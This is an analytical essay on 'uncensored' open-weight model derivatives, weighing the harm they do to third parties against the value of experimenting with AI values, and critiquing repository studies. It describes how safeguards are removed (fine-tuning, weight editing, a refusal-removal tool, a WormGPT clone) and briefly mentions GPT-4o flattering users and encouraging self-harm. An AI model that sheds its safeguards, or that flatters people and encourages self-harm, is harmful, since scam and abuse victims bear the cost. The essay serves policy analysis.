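# Harmful uses of permissive open-weight fine-tunes, and whether they outweigh the value of experimenting with AI values

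## What permissive open-weight fine-tunes are and who bears their costs

A permissive open-weight fine-tune is a copy of a publicly downloadable AI model that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. Makers often label such copies "uncensored". Anyone with a suitable computer can run one, and people use them for fiction, security research, private conversation and fraud. Some defenders value the copies as experiments that show which norms people want an AI model to follow. Critics answer that some of the harm falls on people who never joined the experiment: the targets of scams and harassment, and those whose faces appear in fake sexual images.

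### Open models and their copies

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer sets during training. They determine what the model produces from a given input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights.

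The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale of model release with several steps between closed and open. Some models never leave the company. Others are available only through an app (Midjourney) or a programming interface (Anthropic's Claude 4), and OpenAI let customers adapt GPT-5 without giving them the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight because anyone can download their weights. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Llama is open-weight, for example, but Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to it and has not published the training code. For misuse, the important distinction is whether users have the weights or only have access to a model that the company hosts.

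Someone who has the file can make a derivative (a changed copy) in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional examples, usually for a particular task or subject. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) point out in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and why. A variant that takes less computing leaves the original parameters unchanged and stores the changes in a small add-on file, called a LoRA, which adapts the model to a subject, a style or a person. The teaching guide *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommends that beginners publish only this add-on, since it is small and stays separate from the original model. NVIDIA describes merging as combining two or more models into one. A simple version averages their weights.

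Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits. The model loses some precision but becomes small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, traces the use of compressed language models on home computers to March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run one on a MacBook. Gerganov said at the time that the program had taken an evening to write and might not work correctly.

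Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, uses much the same categories in its *Hub documentation*: fine-tunes, adapters such as LoRAs, merges and quantized (compressed) versions. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), adapters are the most common derivatives of generative models, while compression is common for language models and very rare for vision models.

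People also modify models that others have already modified. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 derivatives across five generations. Across Hugging Face as a whole, they found that licences drifted towards more permissive terms down the generations, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms, and that documentation got shorter and more formulaic. Someone who downloads a fourth-generation derivative may not know what conditions the original developer set.

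### Why nobody can recall or watch a released file

Developers train most major open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals through further training or by editing the weights directly. Filters that developers ship with the model are even weaker, because users can run the model without them.

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which they found was downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. A host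 can delete its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private disks and other sites remain.

Whether anyone can monitor the use of an open-weight model depends on where it runs. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose servers, and companies that specialise in hosting models. The developer doesn't see the requests by default in any of them. A specialist host knows which models its customers are using, so it could monitor that use, but nobody can monitor a model running on someone's laptop at home.

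The vendor's inability to see how the model is used is also a large part of the appeal. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to a third party, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later without worrying that the vendor has retired the model.

### One derivative from developer to victim

The French company Mistral AI trained Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, and released the weights. Mistral presumably gains users and reputation from this. Once the weights are public, it can't block what others make from them, and the main risk to the company is damage to its reputation.

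Venice.ai sells access to AI models, some of them explicitly uncensored. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company commissioned Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, a permissive derivative of Mistral Small, from the creator of Dolphin, a well-known family of such models. The commission gave Dolphin's creator a showcase. For a later role-play model built on this one, Dolphin's creator used eight high-end processors provided by another company, Targon, which is credited in *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*.

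Dolphin's makers explained their purpose in a description that still circulates with copies of the model, including mrrob5011's re-upload, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*. That copy's page recorded only four downloads in a month, but the copy works. The makers' complaint about closed models is largely commercial. They say vendors change or withdraw versions that a business relies on, can read its queries, and impose one set of values on every application. With Dolphin, they tell the customer, "You decide the alignment." They add that users are responsible for what they generate, just as they are for what they do with a knife or a car.

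Most people could not run the original model at home. Dolphin's repository is 47.2 gigabytes, and the model needs more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to its description. Redistributors repackage someone else's derivative so that it runs on ordinary computers. Storing 24 billion parameters at four bits each instead of sixteen reduces their size to about 12 gigabytes. 10a Labs counted 73 repackagings of the Venice Edition on Hugging Face, by community accounts that do the same for many other models. What the redistributors gain is less clear, but one of the largest takes public requests, so standing among users is probably part of it. They bear none of the later costs, and their copies remain available if the original disappears.

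Hugging Face gains traffic and business from hosting both the original and the copies. It pays for storage and risks some damage to its reputation.

Venice made the derivative the default model for all its users and also sells developers access to it. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a reseller's listing, gives the price as $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $0.90 per million output tokens. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that integrate either the derivative or Venice's programming interface, which also serves other models. Most of the types of project it lists are unremarkable, such as chatbots and coding assistants, but at least one project is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller marketed to criminals.

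By this point even the parent model is unclear, because OpenRouter lists it as Mistral's instruction-following version, while the page for mrrob5011's copy lists the base model.

The end user gets a capable model that rarely refuses, with whatever privacy the application allows. A novelist can work with fewer interruptions, but a fraudster can also use the model to write letters to victims. 10a Labs followed the files as far as the clone and did not trace what anyone did with it, so this fraud is a possibility and not a documented case. Srikumar and colleagues map the chain from hardware supplier to user and place "AI subjects", the people on whom others use AI, outside it. The recipient of a fraudster's letter would be one of these people, having accepted no licence and received nothing in return.

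### Costs that fall outside the chain

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who took no part in the activity that caused it and are not compensated. Factory smoke is the textbook case, since the maker and the buyer of the steel both benefit while the neighbours get the soot. In the Venice example, everyone from Mistral to the user chose to take part, but the target of a scam did not, and the price of a million tokens does not include the target's loss.

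Spillovers can also be good. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR reporter Huo Jingnan in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) that models without guardrails help in catching bad actors and in cybersecurity research. The people this work protects benefit without paying for it, and a fair assessment has to count that benefit.

Harm to the user is a separate matter from harm to third parties. In the same report, Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, described modified models that responded to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and worried about how this would affect someone with no other company. If only that person is harmed, the harm falls on someone who chose to run the model. It may be very serious, but the arguments about it concern consent, paternalism and the protection of children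 rather than externalities. If the person builds the bomb and injures others, those injuries are externalities and belong in this section. The same conversation can lead to either outcome, so whether a harm is an externality depends on who is hurt rather than on what the model wrote.

Srikumar and colleagues make a related distinction between product safety, which concerns risks to individual users, and public safety, where their examples are biological weapons and disinformation. Neither term quite fits the harm to someone whose former partner makes a fake sexual image of them. The victim is not a user, and "the public" suggests a much broader group than one identifiable person.

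The makers reply that the person who misuses a model is to blame for the harm. Dolphin makes this point with a comparison to knives. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told WYSU's listeners, in effect, that criminals will use AI models because models are tools. This is hard to dispute as a claim about blame, but it doesn't compensate the victim. A victim can be compensated only if someone finds the user and the user has money. Finding the user is harder when the model ran on a home computer, because no company has a record of the request.

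There is also no obvious second party to approach. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, Srikumar and colleagues suggest useful steps for almost every participant. Developers can screen training data, modifiers can add filters, hosts can moderate models tailored to such images, and applications can take reports. They also warn that, with so many participants, nobody may take responsibility. Casper and colleagues add that the stages of modification often take place in different jurisdictions.

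### Three kinds of derivative

The term "uncensored models" covers at least three kinds of model that differ greatly in the harm they do to other people, though public debate tends to treat them as one.

The most familiar kind is the general model that refuses less, such as Dolphin. Makers of these models remove refusals on nearly all topics, so the same model will help with a murder mystery, an authorised security test or a phishing letter. The harm depends on the user and on the software around the model. The malware generators and similar tools that 10a Labs found were conventional applications running on general derivatives. Their developers made them malicious through instructions and design, without modifying the model further.

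Models tuned to a different political or moral outlook need not refuse fewer requests. Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit of open weights that people other than the original developer can decide what behaviour is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses euthanasia as an example of a question on which people disagree. A Catholic hospital and a right-to-die society could each tune a model to advise families in line with its own convictions. Many people would find one or the other offensive, but both models could still refuse to write scam letters. The idea that variety helps people discover good values for AI applies best to models of this kind.

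Dolphin's makers argue something similar when they tell customers to decide the alignment for themselves. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a model that follows whoever writes its instructions has no particular outlook of its own and mostly just offers an absence of refusals.

Some developers build models for a single abusive purpose. Casper and colleagues distinguish these from the thousands of text models whose makers only disabled the safeguards. Their starkest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic CSAM. The purpose of such a model is to harm others, and it is difficult to see what anyone could learn about good values from it.

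Sexual content alone does not put a model in this group. One of the models in the 10a Labs survey is made only to write explicit text, and an adult who uses it for fiction harms no one. Some files are hard to classify. A LoRA that reproduces a real person's face might be used for parody or for sexual abuse, and its label does not always show which use the maker intended.

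## The market argument for varied AI values and the objection from harm to others

Defenders of permissive derivatives can borrow an argument from economics. In the first half of the twentieth century, economists disputed whether a central planner could allocate a country's resources sensibly without market prices. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1945 that no planner could, because no one person has all the knowledge the job requires. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which applies Hayek's argument to ethics, describes this knowledge as dispersed among people, specific to their situations, and often changing too quickly for a central office to use.

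### Competition as a discovery procedure

Hayek took the idea further in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He pointed out that nobody would hold a sporting contest or award a poetry prize if everyone already knew who would win. Likewise, if a planner knew what people wanted and who could make it most cheaply, market competition would be a wasteful way of providing it. Even which things count as goods has to be discovered through competition.

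Hayek accepted that the merits of competition can't be tested in exactly the cases where it is useful, because if nobody knows the facts in advance, nobody can check how many of them competition found. At most, we can show that societies that rely on competition do better overall than societies that don't. He conceded that the cost of discovery is "considerable", but thought the market should be compared with other methods people could really use, such as letting only authorised producers make a product, not with an ideal. He also worried that if most people can stop a few from experimenting, nobody will find out whether the few were right.

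### From prices to AI values

The same argument can be applied to AI by replacing goods with norms. A company that writes one set of rules for every user is in the planner's position. It has to decide how frankly a model should discuss death with a hospice nurse, or drug doses with someone who is going to take the drug anyway, but the nurse and the drug user know things about their own situations that the company doesn't. They might struggle to put this knowledge into a survey answer, but they can tell which of two models served them better. On this view, releasing models that follow different norms and watching which ones people choose is a way to collect knowledge that no developer has. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many applications depend on one model, they share its failures, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws exposed computers everywhere because so many contained the same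 few processor designs.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, gave part of this intuition a mathematical form. Their example is a doctor who consults several AI models, each with a drug company behind it and each tilted towards that company's drugs. None of the models is on the doctor's side, but they tilt in different directions. Let u(a, y) be what the doctor gains from action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what provider i gains. The condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to hers:

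u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c, with no negative weights.

If it holds and the doctor picks whichever model serves her best, she does about as well in equilibrium (when no provider could gain by changing only its own model) as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

They tested whether such mixes exist. They had one AI model judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person, then produced 100 variants by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mix of the variants had about half the squared error of the best single variant. With film ratings, where the target was the average of real human scores, the error fell by about three quarters. A plain average of the variants did badly in both tests, so the improvement depended on finding the right weights.

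*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a second paper from the same group, extends the analysis from one user to many, with a result less favorable to open weights. If providers can treat each user differently, competition still serves everyone well under a fairly weak condition. It may not if every user gets the same model, as with a downloadable file. Suppose each of two providers wants to inform one user but cares three times as much about keeping the other on a default option. A provider scores 3/4 by staying silent and 1/4 by telling both users the truth, so both providers stay silent and neither user learns anything.

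This probably overstates the problem for derivatives. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tune has much less at stake in strangers' decisions than a drug company does, and people who can modify a model can personalise it for themselves. The group's analysis of survey data, which treated American demographic groups as users and existing language models as providers, is more encouraging. Going from one model to two or three shrank the coverage gap for the worst-served political group by orders of magnitude. Religious groups needed four or five models. The survey answers date from 2017 and 2021, and the models weren't really competing. Still, if the result carries over, most of the benefit of variety comes from a handful of distinct outlooks, and defending those is a much smaller task than defending thousands of derivatives.

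### A maker's defence

Eric Hartford, who makes Dolphin, set out his case in an essay called *Uncensored Models*. He starts by explaining that developers of open chat models at the time trained them largely on answers from ChatGPT, so the models picked up OpenAI's refusals, along with what Hartford sees as American popular culture and a liberal, progressive slant.

His main reason for removing them is pluralism. He writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and that there is no "one true correct alignment". He adds that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and that a computer should do what its owner wants, as a toaster does. He also argues that anyone who wants to give a model particular values needs to start from a model without values, an approach he calls "composable alignment". He concedes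 that refusals are good for popular public chatbots, and that spreading instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal".

Little of this is Hayek's argument about discovery. The claim that Muslims deserve their own model is about fairness, and would hold even if nobody learned anything from that model. The toaster comparison is about property. The composability argument comes closest, because other people can use the permissive derivative to build models with definite values, but how much this contributes to discovery depends on how often they do it. It is also doubtful that they need a permissive derivative, since a developer can tune an ordinary model to Catholic teaching without first making it willing to help with fraud. A developer who wants a blank start can often use the base model, the version from before conversational training, though this takes more work.

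Hartford removes answers that he considers biased as well as refusals, and a reader who commented under the essay asked how he could recognise bias without bringing in his own. A model with one person's idea of neutrality may be a useful addition to the range, but users should know that is what they are getting.

Other makers have taken up the practice. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face and found a growing number of such models.

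### What a download count leaves out

The market argument depends on a condition that Hayek stated in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that a complex economy needs some apparatus that automatically records "all the relevant effects" of what individuals do, and that prices do this under competition. If prices miss some of those effects, people adjust their plans based on wrong information.

Most derivatives are free, so their makers track downloads instead of prices. Downloads are only a rough measure of the value to users, because people download a model when they expect it to be useful, and the count is the same whether they keep it for years or delete it that day. Developers of closed models can learn more from usage logs and feedback, which, as Kapoor and colleagues note, open developers generally don't have. Downloads also don't measure effects on anyone else, since harm to the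 target of a scam doesn't lower the count.

Imitation makes this worse. Hayek thought that competition forces producers to copy whatever succeeds. If makers of derivatives do the same, they will base the next generation on a measure of success that includes the fraudster's satisfaction and leaves out the victim's loss. Collecting more data would not correct this omission, because a larger sample tends to average out only random errors.

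The mathematical papers have the same gap. In both, a user's gain depends only on that user's own action and the state of the world, so the models include no harm to other users or to people outside the market, and giving a fraudster excellent help counts as a success.

How badly the omission misleads depends on whether popularity and harm go together. Let b be the benefit that a derivative gives its users, h the harm that it does to others, and s = b − h its value to everyone. If downloads track b, then the average change in s for each extra unit of b is

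1 − Cov(b, h) / Var(b).

Greater popularity still indicates greater net benefit as long as each extra unit of benefit to users comes with less than one extra unit of harm to others. This is likely to hold for models tuned to a moral or political outlook. A Catholic model, for example, becomes popular because Catholics like it, and it harms few other people. A fine-tune made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent serves its users by harming the victims, so its popularity is a bad sign. General models that refuse less are the hard case because both novelists and fraudsters download them. Download counts can also understate the benefit of these models because they leave out the people whom security researchers use them to protect.

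People who accept the objection from harm to others can still disagree about what follows from it. A strict critic would say that it defeats the market argument, but this requires that most derivatives contribute to the harm, or that the harm is too large for any plausible gain in knowledge to match. A milder critic would say that it weakens the argument. Downloads still show what users like, but anyone who uses them to judge AI values should subtract an estimate of the harm, which someone has to produce. A third position is that variety deserves protection if someone can find and stop the few derivatives that do most of the damage.

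Hayek's own position leaves room for containment. In *The Road to Serfdom* he attacked planning that replaces competition, but called planning to make competition work better "very necessary". He also accepted that competition doesn't adequately solve many problems of living close together in a modern town.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on how harm is distributed. Suppose 1,000 derivatives each give their users 5 units of benefit. Twenty of them cause 400 units of harm each to other people, and the other 980 cause 1 unit each. The total benefit is 1,000 × 5 = 5,000, and the total harm is 20 × 400 + 980 × 1 = 8,980. The net is −3,980, so someone who looked only at the totals would ban all 1,000.

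Without the 20 harmful derivatives, 980 remain, each worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the net is +3,920. Each harmful derivative that a host removes improves the total by 395, because it avoids 400 units of harm and loses 5 units of benefit. The net is still −30 after ten removals and rises to +365 after the eleventh, so hosts have to remove at least 11 of the 20 for the net to be positive.

Containment also leads hosts to remove some harmless derivatives by mistake, and each wrongful removal subtracts 4 units. With k correct removals and w wrongful ones, the net is −3,980 + 395k − 4w.

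| Case | Net value |
|---|---|
| No removals | −3,980 |
| 10 of the 20 harmful derivatives removed | −30 |
| 11 removed | +365 |
| All 20 removed | +3,920 |
| 16 removed, plus 98 harmless ones by mistake | +1,948 |
| All 20 removed, but half of their use moves to other derivatives | −30 |
| All 1,000 removed | 0 |

On these numbers, the benefit of one correct removal offsets the loss from 98 wrongful ones. A crude filter that removes 16 of the 20 harmful derivatives and a tenth of the harmless ones therefore does much more good than harm, even though 86% of what it removes is harmless.

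That result overstates the filter's benefit. It values every harmless derivative at 4 units, but the discovery argument is that one of them might be worth far more. Hayek thought nobody could predict which of many variants would lead to something better. Suppose one of the 980 contains a discovery worth V units to the people who later copy it. The filter gains 6,320 units from its correct removals and loses 392 from its ordinary mistakes. If it has a one in ten chance of removing that derivative, it does more harm than good only when V exceeds 59,280, nearly twelve times what all 1,000 derivatives give their users. A model with unusual norms is more likely to look dangerous, though, so the filter's mistakes aren't random. If it would remove the valuable model half the time, the threshold drops to 11,856.

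The answer is also sensitive to the harm figure. If nobody removes anything, the market breaks even when each of the twenty causes 201 units of harm instead of 400, so overestimating the harm by a factor of two is enough to change the answer.

The distribution of harm matters even more. If the same total of 8,980 were spread evenly, every derivative would do 8.98 units of harm for 5 units of benefit. Selective removal would then be pointless, and the best available result would be zero, reached by removing everything. Defeating the market argument, rather than making it conditional, would require harm to be spread like this. Movement between models also weakens containment. If half of the use of the twenty, with half of the benefit and half of the harm, shifts to derivatives that remain, removing all twenty achieves no more than removing ten. The value of removal therefore depends heavily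 on whether removed models persist elsewhere.

Hayek would have objected to weighing the harm from permissive fine-tunes against the benefits of varied AI values. People in a market pursue different ends with no common scale, and he denied that anyone could add the results into a total. This is a fair warning against inventing a unit to measure them. But defenders of varied AI values who refuse to add up benefits for this reason can't also claim that the benefits exceed the harm.

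### Harm as the price of learning

Defenders can reply that discovery always involves some loss. Hayek wrote in 1944 that variety may sometimes require large sacrifices in the short run, but that long-run progress depends on it. On this view, scams and abuse are some of the harm that comes with finding out what people want from AI.

Hayek's defense of losses, though, depends on someone learning from them. When customers switch to a cheaper supplier, the old one loses income through no fault of its own. Hayek wanted society to allow this because the supplier learns from the lost income to do something else. When a scammer uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the model's maker learns nothing from the loss, because it doesn't affect the download count.

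In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society that must meet conditions for learning as well as ethical ones. He argues that people should introduce the technology gradually, watch its effects and correct it accordingly. Permissive fine-tunes do poorly by this standard because their makers cannot monitor or recall them.

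Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can still change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is often too entrenched to change. Open-weight models reach that point on the day of release, when people know least about what the models will do.

His argument also helps the defenders. Some ethicists have proposed that such experiments need the informed consent of those affected. Van de Poel replies that this would give every individual a veto, however large the benefits to society, and he instead uses four broader principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. So the victims' lack of consent isn't enough on its own to condemn the experiment. Permissive derivatives look weakest on justice, since users get most of the benefit and strangers suffer much of the harm.

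Even if what people learn from misuse justifies some harm, that justification weakens as the same misuse is repeated. People may learn something about a new kind of model's weaknesses the first time a fraudster misuses it. By the ten-thousandth scam letter, they learn nothing more, but the victim still loses money.

### The user's responsibility

Hartford's essay ends, like Dolphin's description, by holding users responsible for what they do with a model's output. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't answer the objection that download counts leave out harm to others. Even if the fraudster is entirely to blame, the count doesn't include the victim's loss, and makers who rely on it will still be misled.

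The reply is also hard to reconcile with Hartford's own concession that a public chatbot should refuse dangerous questions. By conceding this, he accepts that what a supplier offers the public matters too, because if only the user's responsibility mattered, the chatbot would have no reason to refuse anything. Yet a Dolphin model became the default at Venice, which looks like the kind of easily accessible service that he had said should refuse such questions.

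A better version of the reply is that refusals were never much of a barrier to abusers. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay on the training that teaches chatbots to refuse, argues that this training works best at protecting everyday users from accidents. If that is right, a person who downloads a permissive derivative mostly gives up their own protection, and a determined fraudster gains little that he couldn't get elsewhere. The 400 units in the example would then shrink, but it would take evidence to show how far, and the answer may well differ between scam letters and sexual images.

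### Abuse as a violation of rights

If each of the twenty derivatives instead caused 100 units of harm, the net would be +2,020 even without any removals. Removing the twenty would still improve matters, but if nobody could do so, cost-benefit reasoning would accept their harm for the sake of the other 980. Many people would object to this, and I suspect most victims would. A woman whose face a stranger has put into pornography has been wronged, and the enjoyment of any number of novelists does not make up for it. On the rights view, her claim limits what other people may do in pursuit of good results, rather than counting as one more quantity in the sum.

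Economists run into a similar limit. Faivre and Cen (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) make a case for taxing AI, partly because the people who cause its social harms generally don't suffer them. But they think a tax may be a poor fit for rights-based harms, such as privacy loss and discrimination. A tax lets an activity continue at a price, which makes more sense for a data centre's electricity use than for sexual abuse. Fraud falls between the two, since it violates rights but money can repair much of the damage if someone can make the person responsible pay.

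The rights objection is strong, but it doesn't cover every derivative. The person who makes the fake image violates the woman's rights. The maker of a general model has made that easier, but so have the makers of cameras and image editors. A right that ruled out every tool an abuser might use would rule out most tools, and it would bring back the individual veto that van de Poel rejects. The objection is decisive against a model built for abuse, because its maker intends the violation. It has little force against a model with an unpopular moral outlook that still refuses to help with abuse. For general permissive derivatives, the question is how much risk a maker may impose on strangers, which the rights objection doesn't settle.

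In his toaster argument, Hartford also claims that owners have a right to do what they like with their own machines. But that right doesn't extend to harming others, just as owning a knife gives nobody the right to cut other people.

The rights view still requires a decision about how many harmless derivatives a host may delete to stop one abusive one. If any number is acceptable, no variety would survive, because only deleting every derivative would stop every abuse. If there is a limit, then people who hold the rights view are also weighing abuse against what other users lose, though many of them would accept far more than 98 wrongful removals for each correct one.

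## What counts of model repositories show

The worked example assumed that 20 derivatives in 1,000 do nearly all the harm. Nobody has measured the real proportion, but researchers can count the models because Hugging Face and GitHub make the files and their descriptions public. Two teams have done this on a large scale. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each team counted.

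### 10a Labs' keyword search

10a Labs searched for models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything from 15 makers it already knew to be prolific. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is a page that holds the files for one model or dataset). It then used GPT-5 to sort them and removed about 30% as false positives. The rest were 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets that 10a Labs calls malicious.

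The sorting is the weak point because GPT-5 classified the candidates only once, nobody checked its decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not estimate how often it was wrong. A maker can also advertise a model as uncensored without having changed much, or remove a model's refusals without saying so.

Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the jump to Weidmann's tool, which lets almost anyone do what used to take a specialist. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The tool probably explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so people made about 155 a month in other ways, well above the old average. If makers kept up the pace after March, the total would have nearly doubled by December 2026.

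More models need not mean more variety. One account used the tool on 72 families of base model in 79 days. The resulting models differ in size and skill, but the account changed each in much the same way, so they are closer to one experiment with AI values than to 72. Makers also seem to work on whatever is popular. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% at the start of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones.

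### Lin and colleagues' family tree

Lin and colleagues wanted to find uncensored models whose pages don't mention refusals. They collected 17,104 language models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd" and for the names of well-known open models. They then built a graph that linked each model to the models and datasets it came from. Under a principle they call "guilt by association", a model trained on a dataset full of harmful answers is probably uncensored, even if its page doesn't say so.

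They started from 2,436 models whose status they thought they knew, half of them uncensored, and from 171 datasets. A neural network learned from these how to label the rest. For each model v it computed

h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u), summed over the neighbours u of v.

Here h(u) is a list of numbers summarising the page for u, W is a table of weights the network learns, and α(v,u) is the share of attention that neighbour u gets. A last step turns h′(v) into a probability that v is uncensored.

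The network matched the known labels 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for simple keyword matching. But those labels came from makers' descriptions and tags and from a directory of uncensored models, so the score mainly shows that the network can reproduce them. One of its mistakes was to label Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored because the model's page carries a warning about risky output.

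Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models directly with 55 harmful requests each, and concluded that all 84 were uncensored. This check is weaker than it sounds, because they drew only 48 of the models at random, 12 for each of four ways of making one. They added the other 36 because they were parents of models in the sample. Compressed copies make up three quarters of the 11,598 models but only 12 of the random draws. Even though all 12 were uncensored, the error rate for compressed copies could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out a method that is mostly wrong, but the method could still have mislabelled a thousand copies.

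### Why the totals differ

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| All models | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Models without the copies | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| What qualifies | Any model without proper safeguards | A model whose maker removed its safeguards |

The counts of 3,471 and 11,598 aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only one team's originals and the second includes both the other team's originals and copies. Without the copies, Lin and colleagues have 2,951 models and 10a Labs has 4,018, counting merges. Redistributors often publish the same derivative at several levels of compression, so the number of copies reflects how easy a model is to get, not how many different models exist.

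The periods overlap by only 18 months, and the definitions differ. Lin and colleagues seem to have counted a broader range of models. They found 872 new models in March 2025, while 10a Labs' monthly figure peaked at between 879 and 1,077 in early 2026, after Weidmann's tool had sped up production. Searching for sexual terms would have included erotic role-play models whether or not anyone had changed their refusal behavior.

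Other counts fall in between. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories, and WYSU reported in 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models made with one refusal-removing technique, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' 3,471 is probably the best available figure for the number of distinct permissive derivatives, because its definition fits the question, but it leaves out private repositories and other hosts.

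### Nineteen million downloads of Mistral 7B

Lin and colleagues report that one uncensored model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. It is a pretrained base model rather than a permissive derivative, and it had no refusals for anyone to remove. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* says that it has no moderation mechanisms because it is a base model. The second model on the list, with 12 million downloads, is the company's own conversational version, which Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B Instruct v01* describes as a quick demonstration, also without moderation.

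The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Seven of the ten most downloaded are official releases from Mistral AI or from EleutherAI, a research group that published some of the first open language models. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. Without them the average drops to about 9,200, which is still far above the typical model, since only 8% of the models passed 10,000 downloads. No Dolphin model or model with "uncensored" in its name is among the ten most downloaded, but both kinds are in the top ten by "likes", which users have to give deliberately.

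People download base models for many ordinary reasons. For example, a company might build a customer-service bot on one. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required access to the weights. Projects like these can add to download counts without reflecting any demand for a model that refuses less.

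It still makes sense to include base models in a survey of what criminals could use, since the original WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, one of the seven. But the 19 million figure is a nearly useless measure of how many people want permissive models.

Even for real permissive derivatives, download counts do not measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every web request for certain files, including requests that check a file's details without fetching it, according to its *Models Download Stats*. The figures also include repeat requests by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts could add hundreds of downloads in a month. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) avoids some of this by using the host's internal, deduplicated data, which it describes as more precise than the public numbers.

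Hugging Face's download figures also undercount use. Someone who downloads a model can pass it to friends, and Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied on five other platforms, whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't count.

Downloads are concentrated among a few providers. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, and the top 20 providers for nearly 86%. (10a Labs mistakenly cites the 60% as a share of models.) This concentration would matter a great deal for containment if the popular derivatives were also the harmful ones, but the download data can't show whether they are.

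### What developers build

Applications are better evidence of use, because a developer has to decide what the model is for. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Another 92 projects are for erotic role-play or stories, and 9 are malware generators. Most of the projects are obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a like, an average of about seven each.

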